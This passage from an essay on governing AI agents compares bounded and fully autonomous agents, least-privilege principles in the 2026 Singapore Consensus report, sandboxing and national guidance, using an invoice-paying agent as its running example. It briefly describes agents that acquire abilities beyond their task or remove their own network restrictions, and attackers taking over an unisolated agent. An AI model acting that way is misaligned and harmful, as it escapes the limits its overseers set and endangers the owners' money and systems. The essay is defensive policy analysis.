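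Competition puts the least pressure on developers to remove limits where a mistake would cost the buyer more than the limit does. A company has little reason to let an invoice agent open new bank accounts, but much more reason to remove the limits from an agent that makes money by finding opportunities nobody has thought of. Drexler considers it possible, or even likely, that people will build agents with open-ended goals such as maximising money, and says such agents present particularly difficult problems. It is therefore plausible that developers will accept the cost of limits for much routine work, but doubtful that they will for the agents that most need them.

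### The dispute over full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, argues that the risks to people grow as users give a system more control, and that systems which leave some control with people offer a better balance of risk and benefit. The paper ranks systems by how much control the model has over the program it runs in. The ranking runs from systems where the model's output has no effect on what the program does next to those where the model writes and runs new code.

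One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that thousands of Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the warning against other systems and found it was wrong. A fully automatic response could have started a nuclear war.

Gwern had already collected examples to the contrary. When people first teamed up with computers to play chess, the human partner improved the team. From around 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Gwern also notes that human error causes most airline accidents, and that it's unclear whether pilots who oversee an autopilot make flights safer on balance. People who rarely intervene lose the skill to do it well.

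These examples are a strong argument against keeping a person in the loop just to catch technical mistakes. But the bookkeeper is also there because the money belongs to her company, and she can decide not to pay the caterer even if the agent reads invoices better than she does.

The ranking by Mitchell and colleagues also fits the problem imperfectly. CaMeL's planner writes a new program for every request, but a strict interpreter controls what the program can do. A simpler agent that never writes code could still empty the company's account if it had an unrestricted payment tool. Safety depends less on whether the model writes code than on whether anything outside the model limits the code's effects. If the ranking reflected this, their conclusion would be close to the defensible part of the argument for bounded agents, that nobody should give an agent consequential powers without an outside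 limit and a person who can stop it.

A rule that allows only bounded agents is less restrictive than a ban on general-purpose agents. A company could still use the same general model for invoices, letters and travel bookings, with different permissions for each job. The rule would also allow open-ended research in a sandbox, as long as the sandbox really was closed.

### What official guidance asks for

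The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Its first principle is least privilege for each task. An agent's permissions should change as its task does, and any wider access should require explicit authorisation. Kanchi considers least privilege for each task unachievable at scale.

The report divides the work among the organisations that supply and use an agent:

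| Organisation | Its duties | In the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Tie permissions to the current task, define what is out of scope, and check tool access before each call | Build a payment tool that accepts a limit and a list of payees |
| Deployer | Fit the scope to its own setting, require new authorisation outside it, and avoid excessive access to the host computer | Set the €1,000 limit and decide who may approve exceptions |
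| Cloud platform | Provide isolated environments with restricted files and network access | Block every connection except mail, supplier list and bank |

Whoever controls the finished product is supposed to enforce the isolation. This is simple when one company makes the model, the agent and the product, but much harder with open-source software. Huawei Cloud warns that without isolation, OpenClaw runs directly on the host computer with the user's own permissions, so an attacker who takes over the agent controls the computer. A small company that installs it becomes the deployer and takes on duties it may not know about.

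The report also recommends combining filesystem and network isolation, citing Anthropic's work on sandboxes for Claude Code. An agent with unrestricted network access can send private data out even if it can't change system files, and an agent that can change system files may be able to remove the restriction on its network access.

Governments give similar advice. Under Singapore's framework for agents, developers should limit the tools available to each agent and enforce the limit through authentication and authorisation. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology recommends that agents have only the privileges their task needs and never run as administrators. In the United States, the federal standards agency NIST and its AI centre CAISI have suggested different levels of trust for different settings, and they launched an initiative on agent standards in 2026. Several national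 cybersecurity agencies have also published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, one of the sources for the list of hazards in the Singapore report. The first hazard on that list is an agent that acquires or uses abilities beyond what its task requires.

Almost all of this is voluntary. The Singapore report states that least privilege is not yet an enforceable regulation, and the Consensus describes itself as a scientific document, not a policy. The EU's AI Act is binding law, but the risk management and transparency duties the report cites apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. An agent that pays a small company's suppliers would probably fall outside that class. Even for high-risk systems, the transparency article requires developers to explain what a system can do and where its limits are, but it doesn't require narrow permissions.

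Voluntary advice doesn't solve the problem of cost. The Singapore Consensus says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to use them. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that, above some threshold of risk or capability, developers themselves should have to show that their systems are safe, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. This rule would apply to competitors too, so developers would no longer lose business to them by being careful.

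Without a law of that kind, the bookkeeper's company has to rely on its contracts. They could require the agent's developer to run a check outside the model on every payment, require the cloud platform to block unlisted connections, and state who bears the loss if either fails.
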